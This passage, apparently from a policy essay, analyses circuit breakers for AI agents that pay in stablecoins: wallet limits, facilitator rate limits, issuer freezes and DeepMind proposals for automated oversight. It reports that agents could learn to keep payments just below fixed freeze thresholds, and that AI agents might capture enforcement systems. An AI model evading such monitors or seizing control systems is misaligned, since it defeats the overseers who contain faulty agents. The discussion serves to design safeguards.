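Wallet providers can prevent most of the loss before an issuer hears about it. *Hardening x402* proposes software that intercepts an agent's payments and blocks any above a per-purchase or daily limit. The per-purchase limit would stop payment of the 5,000 USDC quote, which no freeze could have stopped in time. *AgentBank* (2026) puts such limits in a smart contract, with proven bounds on how much the agent can spend under the owner's mandate. This is safer than a limit in the agent's own software, which a fault in the agent might bypass.

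Facilitators could also slow agents down without freezing anyone's money. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), three facilitators process most x402 payments, so a rule that all three adopted would cover much of the traffic. For example, they could accept no more than one payment a second from the same wallet until its owner confirmed that the payments were intentional.

| Limit for the 10,000 wallets | Who applies it | Most they could move in 56 minutes | How to get around it |
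|---|---|---|---|
| $20 per wallet per day | Owner or wallet provider | $200,000 | Use a wallet without a limit |
| One payment a second per wallet | Facilitators | $336,000 | Use another facilitator |
| $20 at once, then $20 an hour | Issuer, in the token contract | $387,000 | Open more addresses |
| Freeze after 56 minutes | Issuer | $3.4 million | Switch tokens or addresses |

The limits are invented, and a business that needs to spend more would set them higher. The first three matter because they take effect without anybody having to notice a problem. But wallet limits depend on the owner. Someone who wants an agent to cause harm won't set one, and someone who never thought about it will have one only if wallet providers make it the default. Issuers would still be useful against owners determined to cause harm, but those owners are also the most likely to switch tokens.

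### Circuit breakers in research on agent economies

Researchers at Google DeepMind have made the most developed proposals for emergency brakes on agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends three tiers of oversight. Automated overseers watch the market and flag anomalies. Other automated systems can then temporarily hold accounts or transactions while they gather data, and human experts review only the hardest cases. This is meant to contain a malfunctioning agent before it sets off something like the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs are thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

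A follow-up paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), covers when to intervene in more detail. It suggests watching for signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or one group taking over a resource. The response would start with higher transaction costs or rate limits for unusually fast agents and could extend to pausing all non-essential agent activity. After a halt, the system would resume once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

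Neither paper gives stablecoin issuers a role. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, an "issuer" is whoever signs an agent's digital credentials. Both papers assume much more structure than x402 has. In the later paper, every agent has a registered identity tied to a legal owner, and overseers can trace the tasks it has passed to other agents. An overseer with that information could stop the faulty agent directly, without guessing which addresses belonged to it. Circle could carry out a hold for such an overseer, but the ledger doesn't contain enough information for Circle to do the overseer's job.

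Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving agents their own currency, to partly shield everyone else's money from trouble in the agent economy. If that currency were a separate token backed by USDC, its operator could pause it while shops and exchanges kept using USDC, which could make a global pause far less harmful. Circle's Gateway may already allow something similar, since agents deposit USDC there before they spend it. But it would be hard to get agents to use the separate token when plain USDC is more convenient. The later paper raises the same problem in general terms, noting that safety checks take time and money, so agents without them can charge less.

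It is also unclear what should trigger an automatic freeze. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, but Tomašev and colleagues warn in the later paper that advanced agents would learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, for example by spacing out their payments. They recommend triggers that change and stay hidden from the agents. That makes sense against an agent that is deliberately evading the threshold, but a faulty agent isn't doing that, and the owner of a wrongly frozen wallet would find a hidden rule hard to challenge. Public thresholds for very short holds, with people deciding on longer ones, would probably handle accidents well enough.

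Freezes triggered from outside have some precedent. Wang and colleagues describe a company called Lossless that lets people who have put up a stake freeze an address they believe is involved in a hack, and rewards whoever spots it first. Lossless also allows automatic freezes. Only one address can be frozen for each hack, which limits abuse but is of little use against 10,000 wallets. Any automatic trigger could also be used for sabotage. If a sudden burst of incoming payments could freeze a shop, a competitor could trigger the freeze by sending it thousands of one-cent payments.

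The DeepMind researchers also consider a tiny tax on each payment between agents to discourage them from flooding the market with requests, though they acknowledge it has downsides. The tax might deter an agent that weighs costs against benefits, but the agent stuck on its quotes would pay it every time and run out of money sooner.

### A few companies with the switch

Even if all this worked, it would leave a lot of power with very few companies. Circle alone could cut off most of today's paying agents from their money. It also sells other services for agents, and could be tempted to treat its own customers more gently than a competitor's. There is no evidence that it has done so, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

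Someone else might also gain the issuer's power to freeze funds. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or a group of AI agents acting together, could capture central enforcement systems and disable them or use them against others. The Binance theft showed that intruders can take over a crypto company's most sensitive systems. Intruders who obtained Circle's blacklisting key could freeze the funds of thousands of businesses in an afternoon.

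Issuers already have this power, and leaving agent payments out of their policies wouldn't take it away. Rules could at least make it safer. An issuer could let holds expire after a few hours unless an independent reviewer extends them, publish the reason for each hold, and act only when someone outside the company has reported the problem. These rules would slow the issuer down somewhat in a real emergency. The objection has little force when the wallet's owner has asked for the hold, because the owner is the one who loses access. It is much stronger against letting an issuer decide which lawful purchases may go ahead, as the issuer would have to do in the bidding war.

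Circle also has a practical reason to use freezes sparingly. Tarbert told Congress that a nation that overuses its position in a financial network gives others a reason to build ways around it. He was talking about the dollar, but developers could respond to USDC freezes the same way. If Circle often froze agents that had broken no law, more developers would add a second token, and Circle's later freezes would stop fewer payments.
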